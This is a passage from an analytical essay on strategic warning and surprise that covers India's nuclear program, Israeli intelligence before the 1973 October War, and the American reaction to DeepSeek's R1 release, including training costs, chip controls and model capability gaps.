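Observers had known about India's plutonium program for years before the test. But *Signals, Noise and Article IV* measures "usable warning time" only from when people can reliably distinguish a military activity from the noise of civilian ones. Before then, a government has evidence but no agreed threat to respond to. Some responses, such as sanctions, also require public evidence, because a government may be unwilling to expose a secret source to justify them.

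A civilian nuclear program can leave other countries no time to respond to a weapons program. Suppose a country needs five years to build a bomb from nothing, and foreign observers need one year to become sure of its purpose. If its military program starts from nothing, they have four years to respond. If civilian work has already completed all but the last six months, the country can test its bomb before observers are sure of its purpose.

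| Date | Event | Why it was not a clear warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | India decides to produce and separate plutonium | It planned to build breeder reactors |
| Late 1964 | After China's test, Prime Minister Shastri lets scientists prepare for an explosive | He did so privately |
| 1965 | The Phoenix plant has separated plutonium | Other countries had similar civilian plans |
| By early 1966 | Homi Bhabha, India's atomic energy chief, has said that India could make a bomb in 18 months | He described an ability, not a decision |
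| Spring 1966 | Some Indians say it would take six months | India had still not announced a weapons program |
| 1973 | A specialist reports a consensus among American experts that India will not test | The experts took India's support for disarmament at face value |
| May 18, 1974 | India explodes a nuclear device | India calls it peaceful |

The statements of 1966 gave eight years of warning of the 1974 test if they were clear enough, but there was no warning if the military purpose became clear only with the explosion. If the Indian claims were accurate, then from the spring of 1966 onward even an observer who learned of a decision to build the bomb on the day India made it might have had only six months' warning.

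Critics doubted that a country would secretly assemble a bomb overnight. Wohlstetter and her coauthors answered that assembly in a few days or weeks would be bad enough. They added that the Americans had put together the first atomic bomb in 26 hours, including a break for sleep.

They wanted to forbid countries without nuclear weapons from stockpiling separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Inspections alone would not be enough, because the planned civilian stocks were so large. Under the plans of the time, Japan and West Germany would each have had more than 1,000 bombs' worth of plutonium in the 1990s if they kept only enough to refuel each reactor once.

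Japan, West Germany and Sweden were all accumulating bomb material or planning to, but none of them built a bomb. An analyst who treated such stocks as proof of a weapons program would have been right about India but would have raised several false alarms. A ban on separated plutonium would partly solve this problem, because if countries without weapons programs all gave it up, any country that kept making it would stand out. In signal detection theory, the ban would increase d′, the separation between signal and noise, without any improvement in spying.

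Opponents argued that a determined government could build its own reactor and separation plant, so suppliers might as well provide them and insist on inspections. Wohlstetter replied that very few governments were determined, and that many more were undecided or had sincerely rejected the bomb but could drift close to one through civilian projects. India is a good example of such drift if she was right about when it decided to make an explosive. She based that date on public statements and interviews, which are weak evidence of what a government privately intended.

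She also wrote in *The Buddha Smiles* that the beginnings of India's explosive program had been "clearly visible for at least eight years." This is hard to reconcile with the argument that civilian noise concealed the program's purpose. It also resembles the hindsight she had criticized in accounts of Pearl Harbor, since the activities were visible beforehand but their meaning was much clearer after the explosion.

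### Slow Pearl Harbors

In another 1979 article, Wohlstetter used the term "slow Pearl Harbors" for disasters that build up through small changes, none of which seems alarming by itself. India fits the description well. Foreign help came as shipments of heavy water, loans, technical advice and training for small numbers of engineers. Officials at middle or lower levels could approve these without thinking about high policy. If a decision reached a senior official, its small scale was reassuring, and approval looked like an easy way to please a friendly country.

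An official who checks each shipment against the same alarm threshold may never give a warning, however large the total grows. Someone has to track the total and decide in advance how much is too much. For a nuclear program, a sensible measure is how long the country would need to make a bomb if it decided to. By Indian accounts, that time fell from 18 months to 6 in about 1966, which was more worrying than any single delivery.

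The slowness also makes it hard to agree afterwards that a disaster has happened. Nobody disputed that December 7, 1941 was a disaster for the United States. After India's test, some American officials thought the Indians were right. Others tended to think that the spread of nuclear weapons was inevitable, and perhaps not so bad. Wohlstetter thought the test was a serious setback that would become worse if India faced no consequences, because other governments would learn that the Americans did not carry out their threats.

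The consequences were hard to measure too. Wohlstetter thought India's program had given Pakistan a powerful motive to get a bomb. But Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, later Pakistan's prime minister, had already said in 1965 that Pakistan would get one "even if we have to eat grass," so the test may only have strengthened an existing ambition. In 1977 a new Indian prime minister, Morarji Desai, rejected nuclear weapons, and for a time people could reasonably think that the drift had stopped. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. After 24 years of other decisions since the first explosion, people could still disagree about how much of this outcome to blame on the help India received in the 1950s and 1960s.

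## The October War of 1973

India's nuclear program took shape among civilian projects over almost twenty years, whereas the Egyptian and Syrian armies massed near Israeli lines within a few weeks in the autumn of 1973, in view of Israeli observation posts and aircraft. Israel also had Egypt's war plan and a spy close to the Egyptian president. Even so, it began a large call-up of reservists only hours before the two countries attacked at about 2 p.m. on October 6, which was Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year. Israel had 2,656 dead and 7,250 wounded in the war, according to Brookings' *Enigma*.

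In June 1967 Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground and, within six days, captured the Sinai Peninsula from Egypt and the Golan Heights from Syria. The new borders gave Israel more room to absorb an attack, but reservists made up about 80 percent of its army and needed time to reach the front. General Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, promised 48 hours' warning. All Israeli war plans relied on this notice, according to Gawrych's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*. The air force would use the two days to attack the enemy's air defenses while the reservists mobilized. The Agranat Commission (1974), Israel's official inquiry into the war, found no grounds for such an absolute promise.

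### The Concept

Israeli intelligence officers assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyze the main airfields, and that Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt. These assumptions became known as "the Concept."

The assumption rested on good evidence. Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of former Egyptian president Gamal Abdel Nasser, had volunteered to spy for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. He reported that Nasser's successor, Anwar Sadat, thought he needed long-range fighter-bombers and Scud missiles before he could fight. Many Egyptian generals agreed that the country was not ready. In January 1972 the war minister argued against an early war, and Egyptian staff studies predicted 17,000 casualties in the Suez Canal crossing alone.

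In October 1972 Sadat replaced his war minister with one who would accept a limited war. Under the new plan, the army would cross the canal, hold a strip of Sinai under the protection of anti-aircraft missiles, and inflict enough losses to restart diplomacy. Egypt no longer needed to match Israel's air force. According to Brookings, Marwan reported this change too, some time after April 1973.

Like a good indicator, the Concept named in advance something observable that should happen before a war, but it was based on a plan that Sadat had dropped. Scuds reached Egypt in August 1973, yet as late as October 5 Marwan described the country's new surface-to-surface missiles as not yet operational. An analyst who watched only for long-range weapons could still think war was years away.

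The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* defends the Concept as the kind of working assumption every analyst needs. That fairly describes how the Concept began, but the way senior officers used it in September and October is harder to defend.

### The warnings and their explanations

The table lists the main warnings, as described by Brookings, Gawrych, the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*, and Ben-Zvi's *Perception, Misperception and Surprise in the Yom Kippur War* (1995).

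| Date in 1973 | Warning | How Israeli intelligence treated it |
|---|---|---|
| From September 24 | Syrian tanks and anti-aircraft missiles mass near the Golan | Syria fears an Israeli attack or wants revenge for a lost air battle |
| September 25 | King Hussein of Jordan secretly tells Prime Minister Golda Meir that Syria's army is in position to attack and that Egypt would probably join in | Too vague, and probably guesswork |
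| September 29 to October 1 | Egypt stockpiles ammunition, clears minefields and brings bridges to the canal | A routine exercise |
| September 30 | The CIA passes on a report that five Syrian divisions are ready to attack | Alarmist |
| October 1 and 3 | A lieutenant in Southern Command submits documents on Egypt's war preparations | Ignored |
| October 4 and 5 | Soviet aircraft arrive to evacuate families from Egypt and Syria | Puzzling, but war still unlikely |
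| Night of October 5 | Marwan says both countries will attack the next day | Accepted, less than ten hours before the attack |

To make the exercise convincing, Egypt announced the maneuvers in advance, publicly demobilized 20,000 soldiers on October 4 and spread rumors that Sadat was ill. It also told very few people the truth. Of the 4,000 Egyptian prisoners the Israelis later questioned, only one had known on October 3 that war would start on October 6, so spies among ordinary soldiers could not have supplied the date.

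The exercise could plausibly explain the troops and bridges, but not the departure of Soviet families. The Israelis intercepted a call in which Iraq's ambassador in Moscow said the Soviets were leaving because they expected an attack. Military intelligence then produced a 43-paragraph assessment that still rated war improbable.

Each harmless explanation also made the overall estimate less likely to be right. Suppose an analyst gave a 70 percent chance to each of three claims: that Syria was only nervous, that Egypt was only exercising and that the Soviets were leaving for an unrelated reason. If the claims were independent, the chance that all three were true would be about 34 percent. An analyst who examined the reports one at a time could find every explanation reasonable and still badly underestimate the danger.

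The warnings did have some effect. Defense Minister Moshe Dayan noticed that Syria had placed its anti-aircraft missiles near the front instead of around Damascus. He visited the Golan on September 26. By the time war began, reinforcements had raised the number of Israeli tanks there from about 70 to between 177 and 188, depending on the source. Gawrych credits the late reinforcements with saving the Golan from capture.

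### The cry-wolf effect

In April 1973 Marwan sent the Mossad a code word that meant war was imminent, and said that it would begin in mid-May. Zeira's agency thought this very unlikely, but the government called up some reservists at the request of General David Elazar, the army's chief of staff. No attack followed, and Gawrych says the call-up came "at great cost to the treasury."

People usually describe the cry-wolf effect as a loss of trust in whoever gave the false alarm, but in this case it also increased trust in the skeptics. At a meeting with Meir on October 3, Aryeh Shalev, who ran research for military intelligence, reminded her that his agency had been right in May. Gawrych thinks that memory was an important reason commanders hardly questioned the new estimate. But Marwan kept much of his credibility. When he used the code word again on October 5, the head of the Mossad, Zvi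 Zamir, flew to London to meet him, and the government acted on his report the next morning.

May was also a poor precedent for October. In May, Syria had about 250 tanks and 2 anti-aircraft missile batteries near the front. By October 3, it had 850 tanks and 31 batteries there.

Another reason not to give Zeira much credit for May is that the call-up may have stopped a real attack, making a correct warning look false. Suppose Marwan's spring warning had an even chance of being right, and a visible mobilization had an 80 percent chance of stopping a real attack. A quiet May should then have lowered the probability that he was right only from 50 to 44 percent. If mobilization had no chance of stopping an attack, that probability should have fallen to zero.

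It is unclear whether the alert deterred Egypt. After its exercise ended in May, Egypt left much of its artillery and bridging equipment near the canal. It might have done so because it had postponed an attack, or because it had always intended to attack later.

The same problem arose the night before the war. In the message published in the Israel State Archives' *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior*, Marwan suggested that news reports showing Israel knew the plan might still prevent the attack. Zamir proposed releasing the information. If Israel had done so and Sadat had backed down, Marwan would have appeared to raise two false alarms in six months, and Zeira would have seemed right both times.

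If an attacker gives up after the victim mobilizes, historians have no attack to count, which makes it hard to judge how often surprise attacks work. *Strategic Surprise—Always?* (Gat, 2024) argues that surprise succeeded every time anyone tried it in the twentieth century, but attempts abandoned this way would be missing from the record.

### How a conception survives

Kam, who had worked as an analyst in Israel's defense ministry, examined eleven cases of surprise attack in his 1988 book and traced mistakes from the individual analyst to the small group, the organization and the political leader. The 1973 war shows how errors at these levels can reinforce one another.

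An analyst who expects no war can usually fit an ambiguous report into that expectation. Kam wrote that Israeli analysts started from the belief that the Arabs would not attack for two or three years, and fitted every new development into it. An analyst may then count such a report as further support for the belief, even though it would have looked much the same if war were coming. *Intelligence Failure and Need for Cognitive Closure* (Bar-Joseph and Kruglanski, 2003) adds that the desire for a definite answer can make a person reluctant to reopen a settled question.

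Colleagues might correct the mistake, but a group can also discourage dissent. Zusia Keniezer, the officer in charge of the Jordan desk, listened to Hussein's meeting with Meir and concluded that Egypt and Syria were going to war. Shalev called him an alarmist. Keinon's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* describes how superiors reprimanded an officer for predicting a Syrian attack. By October 5, five of the six senior analysts who covered Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely, but the leaders who received the agency's estimate did not know this.

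The organization of Israeli intelligence made such disagreements hard to see. Only military intelligence produced national assessments. The Mossad collected information but had no authority to challenge those assessments, and nobody invited Zamir to the meeting on October 3. Zeira declined to call up more analysts or switch on some of Israel's most sensitive listening equipment. His low estimate of the danger therefore reduced the chance of finding evidence against it, as had happened with the Soviet bomb.

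Kam described how political leaders' views help to create a climate of opinion that influences analysts, whose reports then seem to confirm what the leaders already think. Dayan had a low opinion of Arab armies, and Meir relied on her generals in military matters. At the end of the October 3 meeting, she thanked Shalev for calming her down. The full cabinet was not scheduled to meet until October 7, the day after Yom Kippur.

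American intelligence might have provided an outside check, but it deferred to the Israelis. Their agreement was another example of what Grabo called false confirmation, because the two assessments seemed independent but were closer to a single opinion.

The Agranat Commission blamed Zeira's great self-confidence and recommended removing him. A more cautious chief would probably have passed on more of his analysts' doubts. But the commission also noted that Zeira had held the post for only a year, that the Concept predated him, and that Shalev's assessments never departed from it.

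### Handel's risk paradox

Handel (1977), in *The Yom Kippur War and the Inevitability of Surprise*, concluded that more information does not necessarily prevent surprise. He wanted armies to plan for attacks that come without warning. He argued that a vulnerable country such as Israel should mobilize when in doubt, even at very high cost. This policy sets a low threshold for alarm and therefore produces many false alarms, and Handel warned that soldiers must not relax during frequent mobilizations.

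He also recommended detailed criteria for telling real alarms from false ones, such as the behavior of foreign advisers and simultaneous mobilization by more than one enemy. Both signs had been visible in October 1973, so the list may partly reflect hindsight.

Handel's best-known idea is the risk paradox: "The greater the risk, the less likely it seems." Victims don't prepare for an attack that looks reckless, which makes the attack less risky than it looked. Egypt's own generals had thought a war too dangerous, and on October 5 even Marwan told the Mossad that starting one made no sense. The risk looked even greater to the Israelis because they assumed that Egypt would fight to win, whereas Sadat was willing to accept a military draw, or even a defeat, if it changed Israeli and American policy.

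In *Theory of Surprise*, the American political scientist James Wirtz argued that Handel had not fully explained how victims contribute to their own surprise. Wirtz attributed this contribution to differences in how strong and weak sides think. The weaker side considers what it could do if nobody resisted, while the stronger side considers how the same plan would fare against its own forces when they are ready, and dismisses it. In *Military Strategy Magazine* in 2024, he set out the theory as five propositions and applied them to the attack on Israel by Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza.

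| Wirtz's proposition | The attack of October 7, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Complete surprise briefly removes the opponent, so the attacker meets little or no resistance | About 4,000 raiders crossed the border in some 30 places, killed about 1,200 people and took over 250 hostages |
| The weaker side is attracted to surprise | Hamas could not have seized territory from an alert Israeli army |
| The greater the risk, the less the victim expects it | Israeli officers reportedly had the plan at least a year earlier and thought it unrealistic |
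| The stronger side thinks in terms of an open fight, which it would win | Days before, analysts thought Hamas could break through in only a few places |
| War returns as surprise fades | Israel invaded Gaza and fought a long war against Hamas |

Wirtz's last proposition, that those who rely on surprise may win a battle but rarely win the war, fits 1973 less neatly. Israel recovered and crossed the canal itself, but Egypt later got Sinai back in a peace treaty. Sadat did not need to win the war, because he had chosen a goal that a brief military success could achieve.

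The theory is better at explaining why warnings fail than at helping analysts decide which ones to believe. Weak groups make many ambitious plans, most of which come to nothing. If analysts treated a plan's recklessness as a reason to expect an attempt, they would raise an alarm over almost every unrealistic plan they intercepted. They would do better to ask what the plan would achieve if nobody were there to stop it. If the outcome would be alarming, a modest precaution may be worthwhile even though an attempt remains unlikely.

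Only part of the paradox applies when no enemy is choosing to take a risk. Wirtz says that staking everything on surprise requires competing parties, but that surprise itself occurs in the victim's mind. People can dismiss a pandemic or a scientific discovery as far-fetched just as they dismiss an attack, so this part of the paradox still applies. It resembles what Schelling called confusing the unfamiliar with the improbable.

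The other half, in which disbelief makes the event more likely to succeed, depends on someone who can exploit that disbelief. Disbelief in the dangers of asbestos made the harm worse by delaying precautions, but it did not make asbestos more carcinogenic. A rival's new technology is an intermediate case. A government that scoffs at the project may not try to stop it or compete with it, which helps the rival, but the engineers still have to solve the same technical problems.

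### Familiar weapons, unexpected effects

Two Soviet weapons became closely associated with the surprise of 1973. The Sagger is a guided missile that infantry can carry and fire at tanks. The SA-6 is an anti-aircraft missile mounted on vehicles so that it can move with an army. Yet Ben-Zvi writes that Israeli military intelligence closely monitored Egypt's purchases of both and reported them fully.

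The missile defenses along the canal were not new either. *Airpower in 20th Century* describes how Egypt used a truce in August 1970 to move missiles toward the canal. By the autumn of 1973 the Israelis also had Marwan's report that Sadat intended to rely on the missiles to protect a crossing.

Israeli commanders underrated how dense the Egyptian defenses had become, how well Egyptian soldiers could operate them, and the effect of using the weapons together. In 1967 Israeli tanks had advanced with little infantry or artillery, and aircraft had supplied much of their supporting fire. The army then put even more emphasis on tanks. In 1973 Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles made it dangerous for Israeli aircraft to support the tanks near the canal. The tanks faced infantry armed with Sagger anti-tank missiles and shoulder-fired rocket launchers, and had too few mortars, guns and foot soldiers with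 them to suppress that infantry. The anti-aircraft missiles thus made the anti-tank missiles more effective, which an analyst who assessed each weapon separately could easily have missed.

Egypt planned around the limits of its air defenses. Its older SA-2 and SA-3 missiles were hard to move, and the ones near the canal covered only about 12 miles of Sinai. The first stage of the plan therefore stopped 7 to 9 miles beyond the canal. The Israelis were right that Egypt could not protect an army deep in the desert, but Sadat did not need to send one there.

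Egypt's most original equipment was a water pump. Israel had built sand ramparts up to 80 feet high along the canal and expected the Egyptians to need 24 to 48 hours to break through and establish a sizable bridgehead. Sixty men with explosives and a bulldozer needed five or six hours to clear one passage for vehicles. A young Egyptian officer suggested washing the sand away instead. Egypt bought 450 British and German pumps, and a team with five of them could clear a passage in two hours. Gawrych says the Egyptians used the pumps in training exercises, but the Israelis apparently failed to see their significance. This was surprise by novel use in Langan Riekhof and Lin's classification.

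Israel acknowledged losing 102 aircraft, more than half of them in the first three days, according to StrategyPage's *The 1973 October War Shapes Israel 2013*. Israel had also lost about 500 tanks, 400 of them in Sinai, by the time it began to recover. These totals include losses to guns, tanks and other weapons as well as missiles. The late warning also caused some of the aircraft losses, because the air force had expected to have two days to attack the missile sites before supporting ground troops. By October 10 both Arab offensives had stalled, and on October 15 Israel crossed the canal.

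Ben-Zvi argues that the Israelis misjudged Arab capabilities more than Arab intentions. An army improves gradually, without the visible break in pattern that a sudden troop movement creates, so each new piece of evidence seems too small to overturn the old estimate. Grabo, by contrast, usually considers intentions harder to judge than capabilities.

He probably exaggerates how early Israel's leaders understood the threat from Egypt. He says that by the morning of October 5 almost all of them except Zeira expected full-scale war, and he dates Marwan's final warning to the same morning. But Marwan met Zamir that evening, and the warning reached Israel early on October 6. The Agranat Commission found that until then neither the high command nor the political leaders had concluded that total war was about to begin.

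Still, their decisions after accepting the warning support his main point. Elazar wanted to mobilize 100,000 to 120,000 troops and to bomb Syria first. Dayan thought 70,000 troops would be enough for defense. Meir approved the larger number but agreed with Dayan that a first strike would turn the United States and other countries against Israel. They thought waiting for the attack was an acceptable risk. INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* concludes that Dayan and Elazar underestimated the risk that the regular army would struggle to hold until the reservists arrived.

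Some of this confidence came from the air force. The Algemeiner's *The Yom Kippur War* (2020) quotes Mordechai Hod, the air force commander, telling Elazar in April 1973 that aircraft could make up for the shortage of tanks in Sinai and hold off any Egyptian beachhead for 24 hours.

### A wrong detail or a wrong picture

Chaim Bar-Lev, a former Israeli chief of staff, said that the Arabs had surprised Israel only in their timing. *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates* (Shlaim, 1976) says that the place and method were arguably surprises too. The Israeli scholar Zvi Lanir went further and distinguished between two depths of surprise, a distinction that *Early Warning Revisited* (Shapira, 2025) describes and applies to the Hamas attack.

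A situational surprise is an unexpected action that still fits the victim's understanding of the world, such as an attack that comes on Monday when the army expected it on Tuesday. A fundamental surprise reveals that the understanding itself was wrong. Lanir classed the 1973 war as a fundamental surprise because it contradicted what Israelis believed about the strength of their army and society.

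The two kinds of surprise need different remedies. Better intelligence about dates and places can prevent a situational surprise, but it may do little about a fundamental one, because the victim will interpret the new information through the same mistaken beliefs.

The October War had elements of both. With the promised 48 hours of warning, Israel could have put many more soldiers at the front and attacked the missile sites, preventing some of the early losses, even if its leaders had kept all their old assumptions. But the promise of warning was one of those assumptions. The Agranat Commission found that the army had relied on it so completely that it had no detailed plan for holding both fronts with regular forces alone. On October 6, Dayan had known for hours that war was coming that day and still expected those forces to contain it, but by late on October 7 he was talking about the destruction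 of the country.

Shapira thinks that Israel suffered another fundamental surprise in October 2023, when it wrongly believed that it had deterred Hamas. He wants intelligence officers and commanders not only to watch for an attack but also to look together for signs that their basic assumptions no longer hold. This would be difficult for people who share those assumptions. In 1973 the job would have fallen to Zeira, Elazar and Dayan, who all expected Israel to win easily.

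## DeepSeek's R1 model, January 2025

The Chinese company DeepSeek concealed very little before it released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, unlike Egypt, which disguised its preparations for war in 1973 as an exercise. For more than a year, DeepSeek had been publishing papers about its methods and putting models online for anyone to download. Even so, American technology stocks fell sharply a week after the release, and politicians in Washington reacted as if the company had appeared without warning.

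DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund run by Liang Wenfeng. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out its working at length before it answers. OpenAI had released a preview of its first such model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how to build one. R1 came close to the full version of o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek also published R1's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough computing power could run it.

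### What DeepSeek had released

*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) includes V2, V3 and R1 in a timeline of important open-weight models. The table adds two less famous releases. Prices are per million tokens (words or parts of words).

| Date | Release | What it revealed | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | DeepSeekMath, a paper and a small model | The training algorithm that DeepSeek later used for R1 | Mostly specialists |
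| May 2024 | V2, with paper and weights | Prices of 1 yuan (14 cents) for input and 2 yuan for output | Chinese rivals, which cut their own prices, and Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic |
| November 20, 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview, online only | A reasoning model that DeepSeek said matched o1-preview in mathematics | AI researchers and the technology press |
| Late December 2024 | V3, with paper and weights | A strong general model trained on 2,048 chips | Andrej Karpathy, a cofounder of OpenAI, who called the budget "a joke" |
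| January 20, 2025 | R1, with paper and weights | An output price of $2.19, against $60 for o1 | AI researchers at once, investors a week later |

The November preview gave two months' notice of R1. DeepSeek's claim about the preview's mathematical ability was weak evidence by itself, because a company with a mediocre model might have made the same claim. But anyone could check it by trying the preview. V3 was a stronger signal because outsiders could download it and run their own tests. On a composite of such tests, SemiAnalysis, a research firm, scored V3 at 94.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was seven months older, at 95.5. By New Year's Day, a well-informed observer had good reason to expect DeepSeek to release a capable reasoning model soon.

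### The shock of January 27

On Monday, January 27, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost 17 percent of its market value, or about $590 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company up to that time. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul 2026) puts the loss across American technology stocks at $1 trillion. Investors feared that if good models were cheap to train, AI companies would buy fewer chips. But the training cost that alarmed them had been public for about a month, since the V3 paper. More people were now paying attention, as DeepSeek's free app had just reached the top of Apple's American download chart. Nvidia's shares rose about 9 percent the next day.

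President Donald Trump called the release "a wake-up call" for American industry but also welcomed the prospect of cheaper AI. Howard Lutnick, the nominee for commerce secretary, told senators that DeepSeek had stolen American technology and found ways around the limits on chip exports.

Several governments, including those of Australia and Texas, banned DeepSeek's app from official devices. In April the Trump administration began requiring licenses to sell China the H20, one of Nvidia's weaker AI chips, but relented that summer. According to NIST, the administration's AI Action Plan in July directed the agency's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to evaluate Chinese models. This policy began before R1, as the Biden administration had announced broad new limits on chip exports a week before the model came out.

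### The training cost

News reports commonly put the cost of R1 at about $6 million. The figure came from the V3 paper, which reported that training V3 took 2.788 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. That total excluded salaries, the price of buying the chips and, as the paper stated, earlier research and experiments. Many people nevertheless compared this estimate of the cost of training one model with the billions that American companies were spending on data centers.

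The figure was plausible for what it measured. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training V3 took 3.4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Over 2.788 million chip-hours, each chip would have averaged about 340 trillion operations per second, roughly a third of an H800's rated maximum for 16-bit arithmetic. This rate is ordinary for a well-run training job, so observers had no reason to suppose that DeepSeek had hidden a much larger run.

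DeepSeek had kept the cost down partly through its model's design. V3 has 671 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. The company's engineers also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which is faster but less precise. Nvidia had slowed the connections between H800 chips to comply with American export rules, so DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that kept the chips calculating while data moved between them.

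R1 was new mainly because DeepSeek published a method for training a model to reason. DeepSeek started from V3 and used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Computers could check the answers to many mathematics and programming problems, so people did not have to grade the reasoning. Researchers soon reproduced the effect in small models. DeepSeek later put the cost of this stage at only $294,000, on top of the cost of V3.

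Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that January that V3 performed about as well as American models 7 to 10 months older. He thought V3 was cheaper to train, but by far less than people were claiming, since Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. He ran a competitor and supported export controls, so he had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement. But his estimate of the lag has held up well. Epoch AI later found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023.

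### Who was surprised

Langan Riekhof and Lin describe R1 as a shock to American policymakers but not to most AI researchers. They blame this partly on too little contact between the two groups and partly on a failure of imagination among observers of China, who assumed that progress required the most advanced hardware and did not consider that Chinese engineers might make up for a lack of it with better software.

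The record of releases supports their claim that the evidence was public. Their evidence about researchers is weaker. They cite a Stanford faculty discussion published on February 13, more than three weeks after R1, so hindsight bias may have affected it. Nobody seems to have surveyed AI researchers beforehand. Karpathy's reaction to V3 suggests the low budget impressed even a leading expert. The investor Marc Andreessen, who knew the industry well, called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment."

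Some people in Washington had already taken competition from China seriously. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had urged it in November 2024 to fund a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first. In December Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive and the former chair of a federal commission on AI, said publicly that China had caught up remarkably in six months. He had previously thought the United States was a couple of years ahead. The same month Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary who had overseen the chip controls, called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand." Yet *Two Loops* (2026), a later paper for the U.S.-China commission, describes R1 as having "surprised the world."

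Officials could not tell from these general warnings which company to watch or when to expect a result. Specialists could have supplied some of these details, so more contact with them would probably have helped. But the observers of China whom Langan Riekhof and Lin criticize were also experts. The people best placed to anticipate R1 were those who had read DeepSeek's papers or tried its models, whether or not they worked for a government. Even they had no obvious way to foresee that investors would panic over a figure that was already a month old.

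The reasoning about hardware resembles the CIA's about Soviet uranium, when analysts took a scarce input as proof of a slow program. Here, too, the premise was partly right. DeepSeek used the H800, an advanced chip that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023, so its results did not show that advanced chips were unnecessary. Liang had said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The mistake was to infer that a company with fewer and somewhat weaker chips must be years behind.

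Langan Riekhof and Lin suggest testing such assumptions by asking scientists and engineers to work under a rival's constraints. A government could have given a good team 2,000 chips like DeepSeek's and seen what it could train. If DeepSeek's figures are right, the final run would have cost less than $6 million, although the research leading up to it would have cost much more.

### Chips, copying and benchmarks

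Confident claims in the news supported opposite conclusions. Some people took the cost figure as proof that export controls had failed, while others thought that DeepSeek must be hiding smuggled chips. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, said a few days after the release that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, which Nvidia could not legally sell to China. Two months earlier, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis had said that it had more than 50,000 "Hopper" chips, a family that includes the H100 as well as the H800 and H20, which Nvidia had designed for sale to China. If Wang was repeating Patel's number, both claims came from one source, and the change from "Hopper" to "H100" had obscured the possibility that the chips were legal.

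Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. This does not show that R1 depended on smuggled chips, and DeepSeek's stated chip-hours were enough to explain V3.

OpenAI also said in January 2025 that it had evidence of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. Later evidence suggests that the practice is common. Qi (2026), a Chinese AI entrepreneur's essay on why American models have pulled ahead again (*美国大模型为何再度领先？*), recounts Anthropic's accusation that teams linked to DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies used about 24,000 accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Qi notes that the companies have not publicly confirmed all the details. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly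 sophisticated use of American models' output, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). None of this establishes how much distillation contributed to R1, but Chinese developers' use of American models gives American companies a way to slow their rivals.

Benchmark announcements are another source of noise, because developers choose which results to publish. On the tests DeepSeek reported in 2026, its V4 Pro model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) used tests it had chosen in advance, some of them not public, and put V4 Pro level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro and OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.5, scored almost the same on mathematics contests, but on a private test of translating software between programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

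*How far behind are open models?* found a similar pattern across 17 benchmarks. Open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private results probably measure the gap more accurately.

### The Chinese lag in late 2026

In July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released a model called Kimi K3, and people again asked whether this was a "DeepSeek moment" (Liu, 2026, *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?*). The German broadcaster DW described Kimi K3 as the latest Chinese model to rock financial markets, and wrote that China had gone from up to five years behind the United States to just a few months behind. But the largest gap Epoch AI found in the years after 2022 was 14 months, so much of that apparent leap came from correcting exaggerated estimates.

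This time governments had their own measurements within days. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on cyberattack skills in British and American tests, while top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

Estimates of the overall gap still differ. The strongest open-weight models are now Chinese, so measures of open models are a rough guide to China's position. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how much earlier a publicly available American model had reached each open model's score. R1 was 130 days behind at its release, counting from the day OpenAI released o1-preview. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, made a similar comparison for cybersecurity alone.

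| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best American models | About 8 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and closed models, cybersecurity only | 6 to 7 months |
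| Raschka, December 3, 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | 93 days |

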